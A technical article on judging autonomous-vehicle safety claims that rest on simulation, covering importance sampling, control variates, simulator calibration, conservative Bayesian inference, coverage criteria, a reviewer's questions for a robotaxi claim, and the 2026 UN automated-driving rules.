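The small search in the braking scenario can serve as a check. The most slippery road had a probability of 5% and the longest delay 1%. Suppose the testers put the slippery road into half of 1,000 runs. All 500 of those runs fail, and each counts as 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, for a total of 50. In the other 500 runs, the car fails only at the longest delay, so about five times, and each failure counts as 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, for a total of 9.5. The estimate is 59.5/1,000 = 5.95%, which matches the summed probabilities of all the failing combinations.

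The probabilities p(x) have to come from weather records, traffic counts and driving logs. In their 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues express the overall risk as the sum, over all scenario types, of each type's failure rate multiplied by its share of real use. A tenfold error in a scenario's assumed share therefore causes a tenfold error in its estimated risk. If pedestrians step out from behind vans in one trip out of 10,000, rather than the assumed one in 100,000, the true risk is ten collisions per million trips rather than one. The simulator still produces about 100 collisions in 1,000 runs, so the test results don't reveal the mistake. Roadworks and new roads also change these shares over time.

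A poor choice of q(x) makes the estimate unstable. Suppose a condition makes up a tenth of real driving, but the testers draw it only once in 1,000 runs because they consider it harmless. If that run fails, it counts as 100 failures and raises the estimate by ten percentage points. If they never draw the condition, the estimate omits its risk.

### Replacing some real tests with simulated ones

Simulation can also make a small number of real tests more informative. Suppose a car stops an average of 4.0 m short of an obstacle in 100 track runs. In simulations of the same 100 scenarios, the average gap is 5.2 m, and over a very large number of simulated scenarios it is 6.0 m. This 0.8 m difference between the simulated averages suggests that the 100 track scenarios were harder than usual, so testers can raise their estimate of the real average from 4.0 m to 4.8 m. The simulator overestimates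 the gap by an average of 1.2 m in the 100 scenarios, but a constant error cancels out because the correction uses only the difference between the two simulated averages.

Statisticians call this method control variates. It works well if scenarios that are hard in the simulator are also hard in reality. Let F be the real result, G the simulated one, and β the weight that testers give to the simulated difference (1 in the example). With unlimited simulation, the variance that remains in each pair is:

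Var(F − βG) = Var(F) − 2β Cov(F, G) + β² Var(G)

Simulation can make an estimate from real tests more precise. Suppose each real test, with result F, is also simulated, with result G, and enough extra simulations are run to know E[G], the mean of G, accurately. The average of F − β(G − E[G]) over the tests then estimates the mean of F. The variance of F − β(G − E[G]) is smallest when β = Cov(F, G)/Var(G), and it then equals (1 − ρ²) × Var(F), where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. At ρ = 0.8 the variance falls to 36% of Var(F), so 100 real tests give the same precision as about 100/0.36 = 278 real tests without simulation. At ρ = 0.3 they give the precision of only about 110.

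With k additional simulated scenarios and n pairs, the factor is 1 − ρ² × k/(k + n). If testers add 1,000 simulated scenarios, the 100 real tests at ρ = 0.8 are equivalent to 239 real tests.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to real driving in *Sim2Val*. They compared logged drives through intersections with reconstructions of the same drives in a neural rendering simulator, and measured how close the car came to another vehicle. The real and simulated measurements had a correlation of 0.995. Using 138 pairs and 781 further simulated scenes reduced the variance of the average by 82.9%, which made it as precise as an average from 807 real drives alone. More simulated scenes would have reduced the variance further, because with these sample sizes even a perfect correlation leaves 15% of it.

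The conditions favoured the simulator. It reconstructed scenes that the same driving policy had already driven through, so the simulated car was unlikely to leave the recorded path. A new policy that takes different paths would probably give a lower correlation.

For a four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between simulated and real errors in following a commanded speed. Adding 400 extra simulations to the 200 real tests therefore helped almost not at all. They then fitted a function that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. But the fit used 50 of their 200 pairs of real and simulated results, so the variance of the estimate fell by only about 6%.

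Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested a robot arm that picks up objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They tested 60 objects both on the real robot and in simulation, and up to about 2,100 more in simulation only. Their method, SureSim, takes the average simulated score and adds the average difference between real and simulated scores for the objects tested both ways.

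| Policy and starting positions | Correlation | Real tests saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one task | 0.72 | More than 25% |
| General policy, four positions | 0.59 | More than 20% |
| General policy, three easier positions | −0.05 | None |

At a correlation of 0.72, the formula for unlimited simulation predicts a saving of about half. SureSim saves less, partly because its confidence intervals are valid even for small samples. Badithela and colleagues criticise the usual intervals for control variates because testers must estimate the remaining variance from a few pairs and may underestimate it. In their experiments, such intervals could miss the true average more often as the number of simulated runs grew.

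They also increased the number of simulations to 50,000 by drawing the same objects repeatedly. SureSim's interval stopped shrinking within the first 5,000. After that, its width depended on the 60 pairs, just as the total in the two-part limit depends on the 300.

Both methods estimate averages, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that an average may miss what matters most for safety. A car can keep a comfortable average distance and still hit somebody once in a thousand trips. Testers can apply the method to pass or fail verdicts instead, but the correlation between real and simulated results is lower when failures are rare. Suppose the real and the simulated car each fail in 1% of scenarios, and half of these failures coincide. The verdicts agree in 99% of scenarios, but the correlation is only 0.49, so 100 real tests combined with simulation give an estimate about as precise as 132 real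 tests alone.

### Estimating the discrepancy itself

Control variates correct an average and leave open where the simulator is wrong. In 2001 the statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed modelling the simulator's error as a function of the test conditions. In simplified form:

y(x) = s(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here y is the real result under conditions x, such as the speed, and s is the simulator's output. The parameter θ is not known exactly to engineers; an example is the deceleration the road allows. The discrepancy δ is the error left when θ has its best value, and ε is measurement noise. According to *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models* (2015), Kennedy and O'Hagan held that δ is not zero, because every simulator rests on simplifications.

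*Uncertainty Quantification in Case of Imperfect Models* (2020) explains that they described δ with a Gaussian process. In its common form, a Gaussian process is a probability model in which errors under similar conditions are probably similar. If engineers have measured the error at 10, 15 and 20 m/s, the model gives a fairly precise estimate at 17 m/s and a very uncertain one at 30 m/s.

Different combinations of θ and δ can explain the same data. Suppose a real car needs 21.75 m to stop from 15 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 s. The road may allow braking at only 6 m/s², and the simulator is exactly right. Or the road may allow 7 m/s², and the simulator's answer of 19.1 m is 2.7 m too short for some other reason. Both explanations fit perfectly at 15 m/s, but from 25 m/s the first predicts a stopping distance of 57.1 m, while the second predicts 52.3 m if the error stays at 2.7 m.

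More tests do not necessarily resolve this. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) states that nobody can separate the parameters θ from the discrepancy δ without assumptions about the form of the error. The initial assumptions about δ can affect the estimate of θ however much data engineers collect. The review still says the method is widely regarded as the gold standard for predictions between tested conditions. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, likewise note that it can give unreasonable parameter values but still predict the physical result more reliably.

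Engineers can therefore use the method to predict stopping distances within the range of speeds they have tested, but they should not use it to estimate the road's grip. They can find the grip by measuring deceleration directly during the same runs. The method suits quantities that change gradually. A detector may recognise a pedestrian at one sun angle and miss them when the angle changes by a few degrees, and a model built on the assumption that similar conditions produce similar errors will smooth over that jump.

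### Starting from what engineers already believe

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out all that engineers know about a car before it drives. Bayesian inference includes this knowledge in a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and then updates these probabilities with the test results. When a car has had no failures, however, the result depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify every probability in it.

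Conservative Bayesian inference requires only part of a prior. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied it to driverless cars, including tests with a few failures. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended it to cars that get new software or move to another city. In one example, engineers are 90% confident that their car causes at most a hundredth as many deaths per mile as human drivers. Many priors are consistent with this belief, and the method uses whichever gives the lowest confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.

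With no deaths so far, that prior puts 90% of the probability exactly on the target and 10% on a rate only just worse than the human one. The odds in favour of the claim start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Every mile without a death improves the odds slightly, because the more dangerous car was more likely to have killed somebody. The distance needed is:

n = ln(19/9) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) = 69 million miles

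If the engineers are only 10% confident in their target, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the distance rises to 476 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million lies between the two distances.

Zhao and colleagues name simulation as one possible source of the initial 90% confidence, together with checks on simple safety subsystems that can bring the car to a stop. A saving of 206 million miles depends on that confidence, so the evidence for it has to be strong. Simulated runs without failures are not enough on their own, because after 300 pairs the simulation could still miss a failure in 1% of scenarios, and a car that causes a hundredth as many deaths as human drivers could not fail fatally that often.

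The method also shows how much more driving a software update requires. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If engineers are 99% confident that the new version is no worse, it needs about 19 million miles of its own. If they are only 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed from the start. This is because the engineers had a strong belief about the old version's safety target, but they know only that the new version is probably no worse.

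A single observed death greatly increases the mileage the method requires. Supporting a claim of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles then takes 3.9 billion miles, compared with roughly 1 billion under two standard priors. The most pessimistic prior for one question, such as the expected death rate, can also be too optimistic for another.

Incomplete records can cause a similar problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. If the log records only that it failed, not how, even an assessor who tries to use the data cautiously can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. Simulated runs stored only as pass or fail lack the same detail, although a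 simulator could easily record it.

### Sifakis's objection to simulated mileage

In his October 2026 interview with 肖, Joseph Sifakis said that describing the test conditions is not enough. Engineers who test ordinary software use coverage criteria, such as requiring the tests to run every line of code. Sifakis argued that nobody has found an equivalent for driving, and that without one there is no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe.

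In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) argues that tests have to cover every kind of road layout and, for each layout, the many ways traffic can move through it. He considers random testing insufficient even over a very large number of simulated miles. He wants criteria for choosing scenarios that cover all hazardous situations with high probability, based on statistics from real traffic.

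He also argues that a car which handles hard scenarios won't necessarily handle easier ones, contrary to a common assumption. He reports that in experiments with simulated scenarios, AI drivers can pass a complex intersection and fail at a simpler one. Such failures matter because easy scenarios are so common. Suppose hard scenarios make up 0.1% of a car's driving. If the car fails in 10% of them and in 0.01% of all the others, both groups contribute about the same number of failures.

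Researchers have proposed coverage criteria for testing self-driving vehicles. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) lists coverage of scenarios, of situations inside and outside the car, and of requirements. But *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reviewed 26 papers and found that 12 did not explicitly mention using a coverage criterion.

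The best reply to Sifakis is that even tests with 100% coverage leave the remaining risk unknown, as Zhao and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper. Coverage measures which kinds of scenario the testers have tried, not how often the car will fail in use. It also depends on arbitrary choices, such as whether 30 and 35 mph count as different situations.

Random draws from real use can bound the risk without a complete list of situations. If a given kind of situation never comes up in a million such draws, the same 3/n rule implies that it makes up at most about 0.0003% of use. The draws have to come from real traffic because a simulator's own library contains only what its makers put in. This part of the reply supports Sifakis's demand that simulated miles correspond to real ones.

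If a car drives 10 billion simulated miles without a fatal crash, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.03 deaths per 100 million miles, 1/36 of the human rate. Sampling error is negligible at that mileage, even if miles are poor units to treat as independent samples. But the bound applies to the simulated car, and the firm would still need evidence from paired tests of how many real failures its simulator misses. Sifakis is right that the mileage proves nothing by itself, but a coverage criterion would not provide that evidence either.

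Coverage is still useful for finding faults. Suppose testers divide driving into 100 kinds of scenario and can do 1,000 runs. The car has one fault, which causes a failure in 10% of the scenarios of a single kind. Ten runs of every kind have a 65% chance of revealing the fault, however common that kind is. If the runs are instead drawn at random from ordinary driving, they have a 10% chance of revealing it when that kind makes up 0.1% of driving, and are almost certain to reveal it when that kind makes up 20%. A company that can do both should spread some runs evenly to find rare faults, and use only the random runs to estimate the failure rate.

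## Judging a safety claim that rests on simulation

Suppose a robotaxi company asks for permission to carry passengers in a city and reports "10 million simulated kilometres without a collision". The reviewer has the company's documents and perhaps a few days on a test track. To judge the claim, the reviewer should ask seven questions in order, because a comparison with reality means little until it is clear what the company claims. The claim and the answers below are invented.

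| Question | Answer that leaves the claim empty | Answer that makes it useful |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly do you claim, for which operational domain and software version? | "Our cars are safe" | Version 4.2 had no collision on trips drawn at random from this city's traffic, day and night, dry and wet, up to 60 km/h |
| Which parts did you simulate? | "We use a high-fidelity simulator" | Everything except the driving software, with delays recorded on the car's own computer |
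| What did you compare with reality, and where? | "We validated the simulator" | 600 paired runs on closed streets in this city, 60 of them on wet nights |
| Which assumptions about surroundings, people and platform carry the verdict? | "Conditions are realistic" | Detection distance, road grip, following drivers' reactions, computer delay |
| How far can each one move before the verdict flips? | "Our margins are large" | A limit for each assumption, alone and combined with the others |
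| What do you monitor after release? | "Crashes" | The same quantities, against predictions written down before release |
| Which changes force a new validation? | "Major updates" | A new detector, sensor, computer, city or simulator version |

### What the 10 million kilometres could mean

If the company drew its trips at random, the 3/n rule limits the simulated collision rate to 0.3 per million kilometres. Human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates have about 2.5 police-reportable crashes per million kilometres, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's comparison, so the simulated car would crash about an eighth as often. The claim still provides almost no evidence about deaths, because human drivers would cause only about 0.07 deaths over the simulated distance.

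Several common practices would make the number much weaker. If the company drove the same 1,000 km ten thousand times in a simulator that always gives the same result, it has evidence from only 1,000 km, and the limit rises to 3,000 collisions per million kilometres. If engineers fixed the cause of every collision and reran the same scenarios until none remained, the clean record shows only that the repairs work in those scenarios. If version 4.1 drove nine of the ten million kilometres, version 4.2 drove only one million, so its limit is 3 collisions per million kilometres, above the human rate.

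The reviewer should also ask for a list of discarded runs. Engineers have good reason to discard a collision caused by a simulator fault, but someone has to decide which collisions those are. If they discarded twenty collisions over 10 million simulated kilometres, counting them would raise the rate from zero to 2 per million kilometres.

### What the comparison with reality covers

Suppose the company had compared its simulator with reality only on a dry track in daylight. In a city where 10% of driving hours are rainy, 30% are dark and 5% are both, the other 65% are dry and in daylight. Roughly 3.5 million of the simulated kilometres would depend on models of rain and darkness that nobody had checked. A track also has no ordinary drivers following the car, so the simulated reactions of such drivers would be unchecked in all ten million kilometres.

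The 600 paired runs in the better answer cover the right city and conditions. But even if the simulator missed no real failure in them, it could still miss one in 0.5% of runs overall and in 5% of runs on wet nights. If each run is a kilometre long, 0.5% amounts to 5,000 collisions per million kilometres. A company cannot afford enough paired runs to bring that figure low enough by counting verdicts. The measurements from those runs are more useful because they show how far the simulated detection distance, delay and braking were from the real ones.

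### How far an assumption can move before the verdict flips

The braking example shows what the reviewer should ask for. The simulated car travels at 15 m/s, stops 5.9 m short of the pedestrian, and has another car 18 m behind it. In the last column, one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Value in the simulator | Verdict flips at |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings: first detection of the pedestrian | 25 m | 19.1 m |
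| Surroundings: deceleration the road allows | 7 m/s² | 5.1 m/s² |
| People: reaction time of the driver behind | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| Platform: delay before braking | 0.2 s | 0.6 s |

The assumed reaction time of the driver behind has by far the smallest margin for error, and many real drivers take longer than 1.2 s to react. So the reviewer should ask about that assumption first, even though a company presenting its simulator will probably prefer to discuss its camera images.

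Limits for single assumptions are too generous when several are wrong at once. Suppose measurements show that on a bad night the car may detect the pedestrian at 23 m, take 0.3 s to react and brake at 6 m/s². Each value is well inside its own limit. Together they give a stopping distance of:

15 × 0.3 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 23.25 m

The car has 23 m, so it hits the pedestrian at 1.7 m/s (6 km/h).

The safety margin the company needs depends on whether such errors tend to occur together. The three changes reduce the simulated margin by 2.0 m, 1.5 m and 2.7 m. If they are independent, all three will seldom be that bad in the same run, and engineers usually combine them as √(2.0² + 1.5² + 2.7²) = 3.7 m. The simulated pass then still holds, with about 2 m to spare. If heavy rain causes all three, the reductions add up to 6.2 m and the pass no longer holds. A company that uses the square-root formula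 should have to show that its uncertainties are independent.

Small variations can mislead as well. Near 7 m/s², losing 1 m/s² of braking lengthens the stop by about 2.3 m, which suggests that the car could tolerate a road that allows only 4.4 m/s². It fails at 5.1 m/s², because each further loss of grip adds more distance than the last. The company should vary each assumption until the verdict changes.

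To judge the claim as a whole, the reviewer needs data on near misses, because the headline result can be the same whether or not the model's error matters. Suppose the 10 million kilometres include 5,000 emergency stops, and 60 of them ended less than 2 m from the obstacle. If the paired runs show that the real car sometimes stops 2 m later than the simulated one, any of those 60 stops could have been a collision in reality. If all 60 were, the rate would be 6 per million kilometres, more than twice the human rate. If the closest stop had instead ended 3 m from the obstacle, the known error could not have turned any of the stops into a collision.

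Nobody can calculate a limit for something the simulator leaves out, such as standing water. The company then has to exclude flooded roads from the operational domain and explain how the car recognises them.

### Monitoring after release

In-service monitoring tests the assumptions on the road, provided the company wrote down beforehand what it expected. Suppose the simulator predicts one hard-braking event per 1,000 km. In the first 200,000 km, the fleet should record about 200, give or take 14 by chance. If it records 290, the simulator is wrong about something, perhaps how often pedestrians step out or how late the detector reacts. Over the same distance, a fleet at the claimed collision limit would average 0.06 collisions, too few for a crash count to be informative yet.

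A duty to report only serious crashes is a poor way to check a simulator. The UNECE rules for driver assistance define a safety-critical occurrence as a collision in which somebody needs medical help or a safety device such as an airbag deploys. That definition suits an accident register but leaves out nearly all the events a modeller could learn from.

Regulators are looking at earlier signals. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that summarises vehicle regulation papers, describes an October presentation by the European Commission, which tested such signals on recorded driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. This is decent evidence that the signals can be used to detect danger, but not that they would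 reveal a bad simulator. Driverless cars may also get into trouble in ways that these recordings do not contain.

Monitoring can also miss failures, because a car that never detected a pedestrian has no late detection to log. The company needs a second source, such as a slower and more accurate program that reviews stored sensor data, or reports from the public. Recorded images also help, because engineers could use them to rebuild an event in the simulator and see whether the car fails there too. A June 2026 proposal to amend the draft global rules would require images from 7 s before to 7 s after a recorded event, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs.

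### Changes that force a new validation

A comparison with reality applies only to the combination of software, hardware, place and simulator that was tested. If the company improves its rain model after the paired runs, the comparison applies to a simulator it no longer uses.

The company need not repeat every check after each change. If it replaces the brakes, it can measure deceleration again and keep the old camera comparison, then repeat some complete runs in case the brakes and camera interact. The reviewer should not let the company wait until after a change to decide whether it was important. The application should state what will trigger new checks, and some of those triggers should come from monitoring. For instance, the company could commit to suspending night service and repeating the comparison if the delay before braking exceeds 0.3 s more than once in 10,000 brakings.

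If the answers match those in the right-hand column of the table and no simulated stop leaves a gap smaller than the known error, the claim would support running a small fleet in one city under conditions like these, but not a statement that the cars are safer than people. Without those answers, the claim would not support either conclusion.

### What the UN rules of 2026 require

The two UN texts adopted in June 2026 require much of the same information. UN Regulation No 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No 26 comes under a separate agreement, whose parties include the United States.

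Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft only on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months. It should therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, although UN News expected the new rules to take effect about a month after the vote. The global technical regulation has no direct force. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start bringing all or part of it into national law, and that a country that cannot do so must explain why in writing.

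Both texts require a safety management system, meaning audited procedures that cover the vehicle's whole life. For the rest, a reviewer will mainly deal with these duties:

- **Credible test environments.** Manufacturers have to demonstrate the credibility of their track and road tests as well as their simulations, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.
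- **Documented simulation toolchains.** A toolchain is the set of simulation tools that the manufacturer uses together. London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, lists what the draft asked manufacturers to document: the scope, limitations, assumptions, sources of uncertainty and numerical errors of each toolchain, and an explanation of any difference from real results.
- **A safety case.** The manufacturer sets out its claims, the arguments for them and the supporting evidence, to show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.
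- **In-service monitoring and reporting.** The manufacturer reports critical and significant occurrences after release.

London works for rFpro, which sells simulators and gains if regulators take simulation seriously, so his account of the draft is more believable where it is unflattering. He writes that the draft prescribes no level of fidelity and no accuracy threshold, only that quality should be proportionate to the risk. The official record supports him. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said in March that the texts rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

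A guidance document will explain the requirements with examples. The draft covers credibility frameworks for simulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). The UN vehicle forum is due to consider the document in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027.

During the drafting, the European Commission proposed explaining that an authority may run its own confirmatory tests in simulation if they stay within the toolchain's scope and capability (summarised by GlobalAutoRegs). SAE, the engineering standards body, proposed that an authority may name situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request more tests or variations on tests already done (listed by GlobalAutoRegs). SAE's proposal would let reviewers check a scenario that the manufacturer had no chance to prepare for.

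### The credibility annex for driver assistance

The most detailed UN text on the subject is Annex 5 of UN Regulation No 171, which covers driver assistance and has been in force since September 2024. In it, UNECE says to judge a simulation by five properties: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces the target data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, how well its users are trained, and whether it suits its purpose.

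The annex starts by asking how much depends on the simulation. The manufacturer rates its influence on the system and the consequences of a wrong decision. A tool that only helps engineers choose tomorrow's track tests may need no credibility assessment at all. One that replaces track tests with pedestrians needs the full assessment, which runs roughly as follows:

1. State what the simulation is for, and justify the tolerated difference from reality for that purpose.
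2. Keep every toolchain version that produced approval data, and make each result traceable to its version and inputs.
3. Check that the code is correct and that rounding and step sizes cause no significant error.
4. Vary the inputs to find the parameters that affect the results most.
5. Compare simulated with real results, for example detection rates, speeds over time and the moment when braking starts.
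6. Estimate the uncertainty in the inputs, the parameters and the structure of the models, carry it through the whole toolchain, and add safety margins accordingly.

The manufacturer should also be able to repeat a simulation run that involved randomness and get the same result. Otherwise, it is hard for an assessor to examine a particular failure.

These are sensible steps, and the fourth and sixth come close to testing how much an assumption can change before the safety claim fails. But the annex only makes recommendations, using "should" and "it is recommended", and gives no figure for an acceptable error or a sufficient margin, so the manufacturer proposes and defends the tolerance.

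### Grading scales and national rules

NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, adds a credibility scale that grades factors such as verification, validation and the origin of the input data from 0 to 4. Separate grades show a manager where the evidence is weak, but averaging them can hide this. A simulator graded 4 for management and 0 for validation would average 2, even though there is no evidence that it matches the real system.

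China published a mandatory national standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, in August 2026. It applies from 1 July 2027, according to 肖. In January, China's representative told the UN working party that the corresponding national rules follow the global draft and add more detailed provisions. Joseph Sifakis, in the same interview, contrasted this approach with American practice, in which manufacturers publish their own test and simulation mileage and no clear rule states how they must prove safety. He thinks rules and compliance tests may slow the technology but will be an advantage in the long run. He advises Caocao, but his complaint about manufacturers choosing their own statistics applies to any country.

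The United States is updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs reports that NHTSA opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 and plans to keep it open for a year. The updated guidance may include chapters on safety cases and on verification and validation "with advanced testing methodologies".

### What regulators had not settled

In May 2026, France held a workshop on virtual testing across vehicle rules. Afterwards, the group still had to agree on definitions, uncertainties, safety margins, credibility levels, the skills auditors need, and which ISO standards to cite, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026). Most participants wanted to build on the new automated driving rules, and the group held that virtual tests should remain an alternative to physical ones.

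A credibility level would tie the amount of evidence required to the risk of the decision. Without agreed levels, one authority may accept a simulator after 50 track runs while another wants 5,000, and a manufacturer can choose where to apply. Similarly, if there is no agreed way to set margins, two manufacturers can follow the same text and set margins of 3.7 m and 6.2 m for the same uncertainty, as in the braking example.

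The automated driving rules also have gaps. In September the United Kingdom pointed out that Regulation 185 has no provision for assessing some of its requirements, and that some of its assessments don't correspond to any requirement. In October Japan asked how to treat end-to-end systems, whose decisions are hard to reproduce and whose failures are hard to trace to a cause. GlobalAutoRegs lists both papers, along with a European Commission overview of testing and credibility items left over from the first versions of the rules.

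It is also not settled which software updates need a new assessment. The threshold is on the work list for the second phase of the rules. The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI through the manufacturer's organisation and procedures, partly to avoid a new approval for each updated model. This would greatly reduce paperwork, but it would also mean trusting the manufacturer's own procedures when an earlier comparison of the simulation with reality may no longer apply.

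Answers will take a while. GlobalAutoRegs lists at least two rounds of amendments, with interim drafts due by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029.

### Does a credibility assessment show that a simulator is accurate?

A structured assessment is useful because it records assumptions before an accident exposes them. A form comparing the scope of each simulation with the mission would have taken very little effort, and could have revealed that Ariane 5's trajectory or ispace's approach route had not been simulated. Records also help after a failure. London expects investigators to be able to trace the steps from the simulation to the safety claim and find where the error arose.

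The objection is that all this can certify a process without establishing that the simulator is accurate. The manufacturer chooses the measures, proposes the tolerance, trains the staff, keeps the version records and reports that the simulator met its targets. The driver assistance annex allows validation to consist of "one or more" of several comparisons, so a company could check its sensor and vehicle models separately and never compare the complete simulation with a complete real run. The annex also recommends that assessors not replace the manufacturer's judgement of its staff's competence with their own.

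The objection is largely right about the current texts. A company can satisfy them by documenting a tolerance of 10% on stopping distance, or 1.9 m in the braking example, and keeping its simulator within that tolerance. The simulator may still pass a car that stops 1 m short of a pedestrian in simulation but hits the pedestrian in reality.

A universal accuracy threshold would not solve this problem. An error of 1.9 m can change the result when the car has 1 m to spare, but not when it has 6 m. London adds that accuracy depends on how the user configures the simulator, which makes toolchains hard to compare. An industry group at the standards body ASAM is working on common measures. These would help, but a reviewer can already apply a simpler rule and reject any simulated pass whose margin is smaller than the simulator's known error in similar conditions.

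The reviewer can also test the simulator's predictions. The reviewer picks 20 scenarios near the pass mark, and the company submits its simulated verdicts before anyone runs the scenarios on a track. If the simulator gives the wrong verdict in 10% of such cases, 20 runs have an 88% chance of showing at least one error. Existing UNECE rules permit such a check, since they let the assessor test the complete toolchain and ask for virtual or physical tests to be repeated if the two do not match well enough. If a reviewer has time for only one check beyond reading the documents, it should be this one.
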